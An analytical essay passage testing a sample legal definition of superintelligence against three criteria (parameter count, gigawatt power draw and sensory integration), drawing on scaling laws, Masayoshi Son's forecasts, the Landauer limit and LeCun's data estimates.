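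*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower figure of 1.9 to 3.4 bits for a dendritic spine, the small bump on a neuron where many synapses sit. But a brain may also store information by growing a synapse in one place instead of another, according to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*. If a new synapse could go in any of 1,000 places, the choice could record up to another 10 bits. This is an upper limit because it assumes every location can be observed directly, whereas a brain has to recover the information from how its neurons fire.

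In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no patterns, so a model can lower its error only by memorising them. They added data until the models could memorise no more, then divided the amount memorised by the number of parameters and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels on a different family of models and got 0.78 bits per parameter.

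The threshold could be anywhere from 5 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^15 parameters, depending on the estimates used. The figures of 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter are close enough to make the analogy look good, and with 10^14 synapses they imply a brain-sized network of 1.3 × 10^14 parameters. Combining the lowest estimate of bits per synapse with the highest estimate of bits per parameter gives about half a parameter per synapse, and the opposite combination gives about six. The range also allows for uncertainty in the number of synapses.

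A more basic problem is that capacity doesn't tell us how much information intelligence needs. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised until they were full. They began to memorise less and learn general patterns only when the data exceeded their capacity. Nobody knows how full a human brain is. Mordecki estimates that a person meets at most about a billion words by adulthood. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain would have room for some 470,000 bits for each of those words. Much of that room presumably goes to sights, sounds and movement, and some of it may go unused. Carlsmith's point about the steel bridge also applies here, because counting the parts of an existing bridge doesn't show how few a new one would need. The words "at least" in the argument therefore have very little support.

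### The complexity of real neurons

An artificial neuron usually multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function. A neuron in the cortex has branches on which inputs interact, and its internal state changes over several timescales. A machine that matches the brain would therefore need more parameters to do this extra work. Critics of the analogy sometimes cite the same difference as a reason to drop the comparison.

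One way to estimate how many more is to train a network to imitate a single neuron. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) used data from a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron with 1,278 inputs to train networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. They compared their own designs with an LSTM, an older kind of network with a built-in memory, and with a convolutional network that another group published in 2021. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's numbers.

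| Imitating network | Parameters needed | Parameters per input | Scaled to 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (2021) | about 10 million | 7,800 | 8 × 10^17 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 210 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | 41 | 4 × 10^15 |
| The same with branched inputs | 8,000 | 6 | 6 × 10^14 |

Every row ends up above 10^14, so on this evidence the objection raises the threshold by a factor of 6 to 7,800. The range is wide because the estimates depend on the imitating network as well as on the neuron. Within about two years, the number of parameters needed to imitate the same simulated neuron fell by a factor of more than 1,000, because researchers had found a network whose structure suited the task better. A better design might lower the estimates again. The scaling also assumes that every synapse in the brain belongs to a neuron of this type, and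 that a machine has to imitate neurons one by one to think as well as a person.

If complex neurons use more parameters, a designer can choose between many simple ones and fewer complex ones. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested this choice with a fixed parameter budget on two tasks: adding spoken digits and predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. Networks with very simple neurons and networks with very few neurons both did badly, and the best ones were in between. On the text task, quadrupling the budget moved the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25. The networks were small, but the results show that two networks with the same parameter count and training data can perform quite differently.

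### Size and training data

The amount of training data matters even more. A widely used formula for language models is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Increasing N shrinks the second term but does not change the third.

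*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The results suggested that developers had been making models too large for their training data. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The team then used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%.

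This was only seven months after the Cerebras announcement, which had quoted a laboratory director as saying that more parameters meant better results. Under the formula, he is right as long as the data grows too. The next table applies the 2022 constants to Gopher, Chinchilla, a more recent model that Morris and colleagues mention (8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens), and an imaginary model that meets the sample threshold but is trained on only as much data as Gopher. The losses in the table are calculated from the formula rather than measured.

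| Model | N | D | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Recent small model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.95 |
| Imaginary model | 100 trillion | 300 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.95 |

The last two models have the same predicted loss to two decimal places, although one has 12,500 times as many parameters as the other. The exact ranking of the models is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in the original estimates, and with its constants the imaginary model comes out slightly ahead of Chinchilla, while the small one falls slightly behind Gopher. The last row also extends the formula to a model thousands of times larger than any used to fit it. But under either set of constants, adding parameters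 soon does little for a model short of data.

A definition that counts only parameters (N) is therefore a poor guide to how well a model performs. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10^14 parameters would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, about 200 times the 10^13 that Mordecki gives for the largest current models. A company could skip most of that data and still qualify for the label "superintelligence", or avoid the label by training a smaller model for longer. Adding a minimum number of training tokens (D) would bring the definition close to a threshold in training compute, which is roughly 6 × N × D.

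### Smaller models that overtake larger ones

Size does seem to predict quite well how many obscure facts a model knows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked many models 1,400 factual questions, including 93 models whose parameter counts are public. The questions ranged from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's score, and newer models scored hardly any better than older ones of the same size.

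According to Li, a model has to store a fact such as the founding year of a museum because it can't work out the answer from anything else it knows. Better training, however, can fit more skills such as reasoning into the same number of parameters. Li cites an estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general benchmarks. If that is right, a parameter threshold measures something closer to how many facts a model can store than to how well it can think. A model that can search the web can also look up facts instead of storing them.

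A smaller model can outscore a larger one even on Li's test, which favors large models more than most tests do. Nemotron-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had trained further, did as well as a typical model with about 490 billion parameters. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, did only as well as a typical model with about 18 billion. On Li's fitted line, 490 billion parameters correspond to a score of roughly 67%, and 18 billion to roughly 44%. Li suspects that Scout's training made it decline many questions, so some of the gap may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Still, a threshold of 100 billion parameters would have included Scout and excluded Nemotron.

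### What counts as a parameter

A parameter threshold has to specify whether it counts total parameters or active ones, meaning those used for each token. The two counts can differ greatly in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters but use only 50 billion for each token. It would exceed a threshold of 500 billion if total parameters were counted, but fall short by a factor of ten if only active parameters were.

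The storage argument supports counting total parameters. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total parameters explained about 67% of the variation in factual scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. Active parameters are a better guide to how much arithmetic the model does for each token. So a drafter who chose 10^14 because the brain has roughly that many synapses should count total parameters, even though most of them would be inactive at any given moment.

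Precision appears to affect capacity less than one might expect. When Morris and colleagues doubled the size of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits, its capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. That is a good reason to count parameters and ignore file size. But capacity must fall at very low precision, because a one-bit parameter cannot hold 3.6 bits of information. Developers do compress models to a few bits per parameter, and a definition that ignores precision treats the compressed copy as equal to the original.

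Zero weights cause a similar problem. The Cerebras machine let users set a share of a model's weights to zero and skip the multiplications that involve them. If zeros count as parameters, a developer can inflate the total with almost no extra computation. If they don't, a developer could still inflate it by replacing each zero with a tiny number.

A drafter also has to decide whether to combine the parameter counts of models that work together. Wright and colleagues suggest getting past 10^15 parameters by connecting thousands of separate models of about 10^12 each, with ordinary software to divide the work. This could count as one system of 10^15 parameters or as a thousand systems that each fall short of the sample threshold. Counting them together seems reasonable when they work on one task. But a company that runs a hundred identical copies of a 10^12-parameter model for different customers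 would then reach 10^14 too, unless the rule counts only distinct parameters. The proposed glass hardware would make such a rule hard to apply, since small manufacturing differences would make every copy slightly distinct. An inspector would also have no model file to open. Wright and colleagues allow roughly one parameter per cubic wavelength of glass, but they also write that any feature that changes a device's response could count as a parameter.

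A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can inherit much of the large one's skill, though Li's results suggest it would have to leave out many of the rarer facts. A developer could build a model above the threshold, distil it and release only the smaller version. To prevent this, a drafter could count the parameters of the largest model in the chain, but the definition would then depend on how a model was made as well as on what it contains, and an inspector would need the training records.

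*An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018) called parameter counts a poor proxy for a model's complexity and hardware needs. In one of its comparisons, two types of network with the same settings took 726 and 233 milliseconds to process a batch of text. The paper made exceptions for small devices with little memory and for models with unusually high counts. A threshold of 10^14 parameters would fall under the second exception, but only as a guide to the hardware a model needs.

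### Unpublished parameter counts

A parameter threshold is attractive mainly because anyone with the model file can check it. For the leading closed models, hardly anyone outside the company has the file, and the companies don't publish the counts. Outsiders can estimate the count from a model's price and speed, but they have to guess what hardware it runs on, and Li puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two or more.

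Li's own method uses the factual test in reverse, inferring that a model probably has more parameters if it knows more obscure facts. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Above about a trillion, the method relies on only two models of known size, so the true uncertainty is larger. The estimates still suggest that none of the closed models Li tested comes near 10^14 (100 trillion) parameters, since the highest upper limit among them is about 17 trillion. They can't settle whether GPT-5.5 exceeds a threshold of 5 trillion, which falls well inside its interval.

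A developer could also easily make a model look smaller to this method by training it to say "I don't know" more often, since declining to answer lowers its score. The method estimated about 890 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 240 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li doesn't think the model shrank, and treats the estimate as a lower bound because the newer version declines to answer more often.

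Even the EU's modest marker of one billion parameters is easier to apply if regulators can demand records or inspect the weights. Without that power, a model's parameter count is harder to check than its capabilities, although engineering criteria are usually easier to check. Anyone who can pay for access to a closed model can run a benchmark on it and publish the score, but only its developer can count its parameters.

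## Setting a threshold in power or energy

The sample definition's second condition, a draw of at least one gigawatt, is easier for outsiders to check than a parameter count, because most developers buy their electricity from another company, which meters it. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is harder to explain why a superintelligence should need that much power, or any particular amount. Perhaps the best-known figure proposed for superintelligence is 400 gigawatts, from Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

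### Masayoshi Son's 400 gigawatts

In an interview at a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Son defined AGI as equal to a human brain and ASI as 10,000 times smarter. He expected ASI by 2035 and, according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Super AI will be 10,000 times smarter than the human brain* (2024), predicted that it would take 400 gigawatts of data-centre power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion of investment. Only the factor of 10,000 is part of his definition. The other numbers are a forecast of what companies together would have to build, and he didn't say how much of it a single system would use. SoftBank invests in OpenAI, owns about 90% of the chip designer Arm and finances data centres, so Son has a commercial interest in people believing that AI needs a lot of hardware.

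News reports disagree widely about Son's dollar figure. Wallstreetcn's headline has $900 billion, Zhitong's *SoftBank's Son Masayoshi* (2024) has $90 trillion, and Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024) has $900 trillion, about eight years of world economic output. The right figure is almost certainly $9 trillion. Business Insider's *Nvidia stock is undervalued* (2024) quotes Son in English as saying that $9 trillion is "not too big, maybe too small". That figure also works out to a plausible $45,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the buildings and power supply, whereas the Reuters figure works out to $4.5 million. Vulcan Post put the price of NVIDIA's AI cards at $30,000 to $40,000 at the time.

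Vulcan Post also reports that Son justified the sum by supposing that AI would be useful for only 5% of the economy in ten years. By then, 5% of world output would be about $9 trillion, so the world would recover the whole investment in a year. This is an argument for spending the money and doesn't explain why superintelligence would need 400 gigawatts.

Son added that 400 gigawatts is more than the total power of the United States, which looks wrong. The country uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 460 gigawatts, and its power stations could supply more than twice that. Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in ‘Super-AI’ isn’t that much, says SoftBank CEO* repeated the claim as more than the "annual power production of the US", which confuses power with energy. Running at 400 gigawatts for a year would use about 3,500 terawatt-hours, less than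 the country uses.

Son's figure of 10,000 comes from a comparison between humans and goldfish. Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a Japanese school handout about entrepreneurs, describes an October 2023 speech in which he said that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person. He said that an AI ten times as intelligent as people would be like a human next to a monkey, and one 10,000 times as intelligent would be like a human next to a goldfish. He was still using the ratio in December 2025, when he told South Korea's president that "we become fish", according to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025).

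As a measure of intelligence, the ratio has the same fault as other whole-brain neuron counts, which would make an elephant three times as clever as a person. It is also incomplete by Son's own account. He said in the same speech that intelligence depends on both hardware, meaning the number of neurons, and learning, but the goldfish ratio covers only hardware. In 2024, a shareholder asked for the logic behind the 10,000, pointing out that computers already calculate more than 10,000 times faster than people. SoftBank Group printed the question in *第44回定時株主総会*, a list of questions submitted for its annual meeting.

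The baseline for the 10,000-fold claim has also changed. In the 2023 speech, ASI was 10,000 times the combined wisdom of humanity and AGI was ten times. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) reported that he expected AI to reach the AGI level by 2030. By June 2024, according to *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024), he was comparing ASI with the most intelligent person on the planet. Four months later he compared it with a human brain. There are about eight billion people, so the first and last versions differ by a factor of about eight billion.

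### How many brains is 400 gigawatts?

Son's numbers are reasonable as an engineering plan. Dividing 400 gigawatts by 200 million chips gives 2 kilowatts per chip, which has to cover the chip, its share of the server and the cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

The plan's power figure is hard to reconcile with the brain's power use. At 20 watts each, 10,000 brains need 200 kilowatts, about the draw of 100 of Son's chips. The plan uses 400 gigawatts, two million times as much, which would run 20 billion brains, more than twice as many as there are people. Comparing computing speed gives a different number. If each chip were as fast as an H100, the plan's 200 million chips would perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP/s, equal to 200 million brains at Carlsmith's figure of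 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

So the same installation equals 10,000 brains by Son's definition, 200 million by computing rate and 20 billion by power. These figures would agree only if the machine matched a brain in both computing per watt and intelligence per unit of computing. Nobody knows either ratio for a system that doesn't exist yet.

The 2023 version of the definition corresponds to ten thousand times the combined power of eight billion brains, which is 1.6 million gigawatts, or about 80 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy of every kind. To meet that standard, a 400-gigawatt machine would have to be 4,000 times more efficient than the brain, but it could meet the 2024 standard while being two million times less efficient. Since the same wattage is compatible with both standards, we can infer almost nothing from it about how intelligent the machine would be.

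SoftBank's more recent descriptions of ASI leave out the figure of 10,000. *It all began with a photo*, SoftBank Group's 2025 message to investors, says only that ASI "surpasses the human brain" and that processing power is not enough without compassion. Son (2026), in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, writes that ASI will far surpass human intelligence and must be "guided by wisdom". Without a number, these descriptions would be even harder for an inspector to apply than the goldfish ratio.

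Son's power forecasts have grown. The Straits Times' *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.5 trillion per year by 2040*, whose headline uses Singapore dollars, reported his July 2026 claim that AI data centres would need three terawatts by 2040 and US$5 trillion of investment every year. He called three terawatts 1.8 times the world's present power consumption. That looks wrong too, since the world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3.4 terawatts. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* noted that he did not show how he had calculated either the money or the power.

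### The case for measuring power

Even if wattage is a poor measure of intelligence, it is a good way to find large computers, which a regulator may still want to do. A developer can hide a parameter count on one encrypted disk, but drawing a gigawatt requires high-voltage lines, large transformers and usually years of negotiation with a grid operator. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which the site has to remove. Removing one gigawatt by evaporation alone would take about 400 litres of water every second. Fans and cooling towers on that scale are visible from the air, and their heat shows up in infrared images.

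Organizations outside the AI developer keep most of the records of its power use. An electricity company meters its customers to bill them, and would do so regardless of any threshold for superintelligence.

Power also limits how much computing a developer can do, and developers complain about it. Son (2024) warned in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* that power shortages could be the biggest bottleneck for AI. He told shareholders much the same in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*.

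One gigawatt, the sample threshold, is close to the capacity of the largest existing sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, ranked Colossus 2 first among operational AI data centres in its September 2026 list, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, at about 946 megawatts, 5% below the threshold. Son's plan would need more than 420 sites of that size. SoftBank has announced a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio and 5 gigawatts of capacity in France, and either project, if completed, would exceed the threshold several times over. The industry therefore expects to meet the power requirement in the sample definition routinely.

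The Ohio plan also shows a weakness in the metering argument, because it includes 10 gigawatts of generation as well as the data centre. A site that generates its own electricity may buy little from the grid, so the utility's meter would record little of what the site uses. Somebody would have to measure the generators' output or the gas they burn. A meter also doesn't record what the electricity is used for. A large aluminium smelter can draw more than a gigawatt, and so could a large cryptocurrency mine.

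### What a drafter has to specify

Whether a system "draws at least 1 gigawatt" can depend on which equipment is counted and whether the figure is a maximum or an average. The table shows this for an imaginary data centre with 700,000 H100 chips. NVIDIA rates the chip at up to 700 watts and an eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. The server figure is higher because it includes ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Cooling and electrical losses add more. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the power drawn by the whole site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The table assumes a ratio of 1.25 and an average draw over the month of 75% of the maximum.

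| What is measured | Watts per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, maximum | 700 | 490 MW |
| Whole servers, maximum | 1,275 | 893 MW |
| Whole site, maximum | 1,594 | 1,116 MW |
| Whole site, monthly average | 1,195 | 837 MW |

The data centre passes the threshold on one of the four readings. If a drafter measures the whole site's power, the result also depends on the local climate. With an overhead ratio of 1.1, realistic in a cold place, a site with the same computers would draw at most 982 megawatts and fall short. In a hot place, with a ratio of 1.4, it would draw 1,250 megawatts and qualify.

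Measuring at the servers avoids this, but then the inspector needs access to the building or has to trust the developer's instruments. The utility's meter is independent but measures the less relevant quantity. It is probably good enough for a rule that only triggers an inspection.

A threshold on peak power must also specify a time interval. During training, thousands of chips pause and restart together as they exchange results, so power draw can rise and fall within seconds. A threshold based on the highest instantaneous reading might be crossed by a spike lasting less than a second, while one based on an annual average would miss a site that trained one enormous model in three months and then sat half idle. The threshold could instead use reserved capacity, the maximum that the grid operator has agreed to supply. Reserved capacity is known in advance, so it suits duties that must begin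 before training, but developers often reserve more than they use at first.

The definition also needs to specify when power is measured. Suppose a developer trains a model on the whole imaginary data centre, and the finished model fits on one eight-chip server. A running copy draws about 13 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If the condition refers to power in use, the model falls short by a factor of nearly 80,000 once training ends. If it refers to power during training, the model meets the condition permanently, and so presumably does a copy that somebody runs at home. The sample definition's phrase "an AI system that draws" suggests power in use, but training is the only AI activity that commonly takes up most of a large site for one model.

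The site could also run about 78,000 such copies per gigawatt. Whether these amount to one system depends on how they work together, which a meter at the gate can't measure. A drafter faces the same problem in adding up parameter counts. A cloud data centre may serve thousands of unrelated customers through one connection, while a developer can train one model across four sites of 250 megawatts each, and no single meter would show a gigawatt. Son's 2024 message describes ASI as the result of a network of AGI models stimulating one another. This makes the problem harder, because such a network could spread over many companies' data centres with no obvious point at which to stop counting.

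An energy threshold removes one of these loopholes. A site that draws a gigawatt for 30 days uses 720 gigawatt-hours, and so does a site that draws 100 megawatts for 300 days. Both could perform the same training run, but only the first would meet a threshold set in gigawatts. However, nobody knows the total energy used until the run is over, and the drafter has to decide whether to count failed runs, preliminary experiments and the production of training data. EU law allows estimated energy consumption as one stand-in for training compute.

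A more careful version of the sample condition might read:

> The servers used to train the system, at one or more sites, together drew an average of at least 1 gigawatt over some 30-day period.

Two inspectors with the same records should agree on whether a system meets this. It still doesn't require the training to have worked.

### Efficiency

The main objection to a minimum wattage is that it favours inefficient systems. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical data, but one model draws 1.2 gigawatts and the other, running on better chips, draws 600 megawatts. Under the sample definition, only the first can be a superintelligence, and it would no longer qualify if its owner installed the better chips. A superintelligence would presumably be good at designing chips, so it might be among the first systems to fall below the threshold.

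The human brain draws one 50-millionth of the power that the sample threshold requires. Doing the 200,000 person-years of work in Genewein and colleagues' thought experiment in a single year would take 200,000 brains, which would together draw 4 megawatts, or 0.4% of the threshold. A machine as efficient as the brain could therefore meet one of the most demanding definitions of superintelligence and still fall far below the threshold.

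Efficiency improves in both hardware and software. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year, which implies that computing per watt grows by about 26% a year and doubles roughly every three years. If that continued, a computation that takes one gigawatt today would take about 100 megawatts in ten years. Software adds to these gains. Li cites an estimate that a model can now match one from three years ago that was ten times its size. Such a model would need about a tenth of the arithmetic for each token. SoftBank promotes efficiency as well as gigawatts of capacity, and Son told its shareholders in 2026 that Arm's strength is its low power consumption.

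So far, though, developers have used better efficiency to build bigger systems, and the largest sites have kept growing. Colossus needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, and its successor had reached 946 megawatts by September 2026. A gigawatt threshold would probably catch the largest training sites for some years. It would be much worse at catching later developers, who could reproduce the same abilities with less electricity.

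### How far efficiency could go

Physics sets a limit on one part of this. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has only one. The laws of thermodynamics do not allow that reduction in disorder unless disorder increases somewhere else, so the device has to give off at least this much heat:

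E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit.

An H100 that performs 990 trillion FLOP/s on 700 watts uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, which is the minimum energy needed to erase some 250 million bits. The number of bits an operation has to erase depends on the circuit. Adding two 16-bit numbers to get one 16-bit result discards about 16 bits, and at that rate the chip uses 15 million times the minimum. Real circuits also erase many intermediate results, but even at 1,000 bits per operation, the chip would still use about 250,000 times the minimum.

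With servers and cooling included, a one-gigawatt site can run about 630,000 H100s, which can perform 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total. At the Landauer limit, the same arithmetic would take about 30 watts if each operation erased 16 bits, or 1.8 kilowatts if it erased 1,000 bits.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and engineers may never get near these figures. The limit leaves out the energy needed to move data between memory and processor, which is a large part of what chips use today, and a circuit working close to it would be slow and prone to errors. But Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle use less energy than the limit by running its steps in reverse instead of erasing its intermediate results. A drafter only needs to know that no law of physics requires anything like a gigawatt for a given amount of computing, and that the brain already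 seems to do a great deal on 20 watts.

How much more energy-efficient the brain is than present hardware depends on the estimate of its computing rate. The H100 site performs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A brain running at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 80 times as many. Across his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain could be anywhere from slightly less efficient than the site to 8,000 times more efficient.

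### Power as an upper limit

Supporters of a power threshold can grant all this and still have a good reply. They don't need power to measure ability. With a given generation of chips, a site can't perform more computing than its electricity allows, so power sets a ceiling on the work done there:

maximum FLOP = power × time × FLOP per joule

On the H100 figures, a 10-megawatt site running at full speed for a year could perform at most about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. With chips ten times as efficient, it could reach 2 × 10^27. A regulator looking for training runs of 10^28 FLOP could safely ignore such a site without seeing any code, weights or customer records. This would help inspectors under a treaty like the one in *Article II*, because they could search for undeclared sites by their electricity use and heat and then count the chips.

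Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to the brain, using the Landauer limit instead of a chip's specifications. Twenty watts at body temperature can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, matching the brain shouldn't take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. His argument supports an upper limit on the computing required, but he didn't infer human intelligence from the wattage.

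The reply is sound for computing, with two qualifications. First, the ceiling has to rise as chips improve, so a regulator needs a current figure for FLOP per joule. The Landauer limit is far too loose to use instead, since it would allow a gigawatt site about 500 million times the computing that H100s deliver. Second, a limit on computing implies no known limit on intelligence. A 10-megawatt site can't do a huge training run, but it can run hundreds of copies of a model trained elsewhere, and nobody knows how capable a model could become with that much power.

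A gigawatt threshold is good enough for deciding which sites must register, even if it also covers smelters and ordinary cloud data centres. A law that classified every site above the threshold as a superintelligence, or treated every smaller one as harmless, would depend on a link between power draw and ability that nobody has established.

### Kardashev scales

Ranking minds or civilisations by power is older than the AI industry's interest in gigawatts. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted possible alien civilisations into three types. Type I used about as much energy as humanity did at the time, Type II used the whole output of its star, and Type III used the output of its galaxy. He wanted to know which civilisations could send radio signals strong enough for people to detect, and power is the right measure for that because a signal's strength depends directly on it.

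The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the three types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power in watts. Sagan's version moves Type I up to 10^16 watts, and each further type needs ten billion times as much. Applied to the systems and forecasts above, it gives:

| | Power | K |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 W | −0.47 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 0.30 |
| Son's 2024 forecast | 400 GW | 0.56 |
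| Son's 2026 forecast | 3 TW | 0.65 |
| Humanity, all energy | about 20 TW | 0.73 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 2.06 |

On this scale, Colossus 2 ranks well above any human being only because it uses more power. A definition of superintelligence in gigawatts ranks individual minds in the same way, although Sagan did not intend his formula for them.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* tries to measure something closer to thinking than energy use by converting a civilisation's energy budget into the machine-learning computation it could support. The conversion assumes a level of computing efficiency, which on the figures above could improve by a factor of hundreds of thousands before reaching a physical limit. The result still describes how much a civilisation could compute, regardless of what it computes.

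*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* takes its name and numbered levels from the Kardashev scale but does not measure power. It scores a system on ten measures, such as autonomy, planning and memory, and combines them with a weighted geometric mean, an average that one very low score pulls down sharply. Power draw does not count towards the score, so a laptop could in principle reach the highest level, and a gigawatt data centre full of idle chips would score nothing.

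## Specifying sensory integration

The sample definition's third condition requires a system to process sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste jointly. Among people who want AI to have senses, some want it to accept more kinds of input, and some want it to take in more data. Others want it to combine its inputs in one representation, or think that an intelligent machine needs a body.

### What an inspector could check

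The number of modalities is the easiest to check, because a specification sheet lists the inputs, but it is also the easiest to inflate. A developer could attach a cheap gas detector to a chatbot and call it a sense of smell. Choosing which senses to list is also difficult. The traditional five leave out balance, temperature and the sense of where one's limbs are, while machines can have inputs that people lack, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A drafter who lists the five human senses has to decide whether text counts as sight. People read with their eyes or, in braille, their fingers, but a language model receives text directly as tokens. For this reason, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against human abilities, treats text as a separate modality.

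An inspector can also work out the sensors' data rate from a specification. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second, each with two million pixels at three bytes per pixel, produces 180 megabytes a second before compression, whether or not its lens is covered.

Establishing whether a system combines its inputs is harder. One design runs a separate network for each sense and compares their conclusions at the end. Another converts pictures, sounds and text into lists of numbers in a common format and processes them together. A diagram of the system shows which design the developer chose, but a trained network may still ignore one of its inputs, so evaluators have to test its behaviour. For example, a machine might watch a person shake two identical boxes, one after the other, and hear a rattle when the person shakes the one containing a marble. The machine needs both the picture and the sound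 to identify that box, because with only one of them it would be right half the time.

Measurement errors allow a more exact test. If sight and touch each give an estimate of an object's width, and their errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two has the variance:

σ² = (σ_s² · σ_t²) / (σ_s² + σ_t²)

Here σ_s is the typical error by sight and σ_t the typical error by touch. If the error is 3 millimetres by sight and 4 millimetres by touch, the combined error is 2.4 millimetres, smaller than either error alone. In 2002 the psychologists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found that people who could both see and feel an object came close to this ideal. If a machine's error stayed at 3 millimetres when it used both senses, touch would not be improving its estimate.

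Two separate networks could also pass this test if a few lines of code averaged their answers. Anyone who cares only about performance can accept that. But if a definition requires a single representation, the inspector has to examine the network's internal workings. Researchers have no standard way to determine when two streams of data have merged into a single representation.

A parts list shows whether a machine has a body, such as wheels or motorized arms, but not whether it senses the results of its actions and adjusts. To check that, a tester could secretly fill a cup with sand and see whether a robot tightens its grip. Fierce Network's *US superintelligence is dumb*, an opinion piece from the telecoms trade press, argues that connecting AI to sensors only creates data, and that a system also needs memory and the ability to act and learn from the consequences. The article greatly overstates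 the case that today's AI companies are on the wrong path, but it is right that buying sensors doesn't guarantee any of these abilities.

### LeCun's comparison of a child and a language model

The best-known argument for giving AI senses comes from Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta for many years. In a set of slides, LeCun (2024) estimated how much visual data a child receives by the age of four. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Its two optic nerves have about two million fibres in total, and he assumed that each carries ten bytes a second. That makes 20 megabytes a second, or about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes over the four years. A large language model of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The child had therefore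 received nearly 60 times as much data. LeCun concluded, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, and much less from language.

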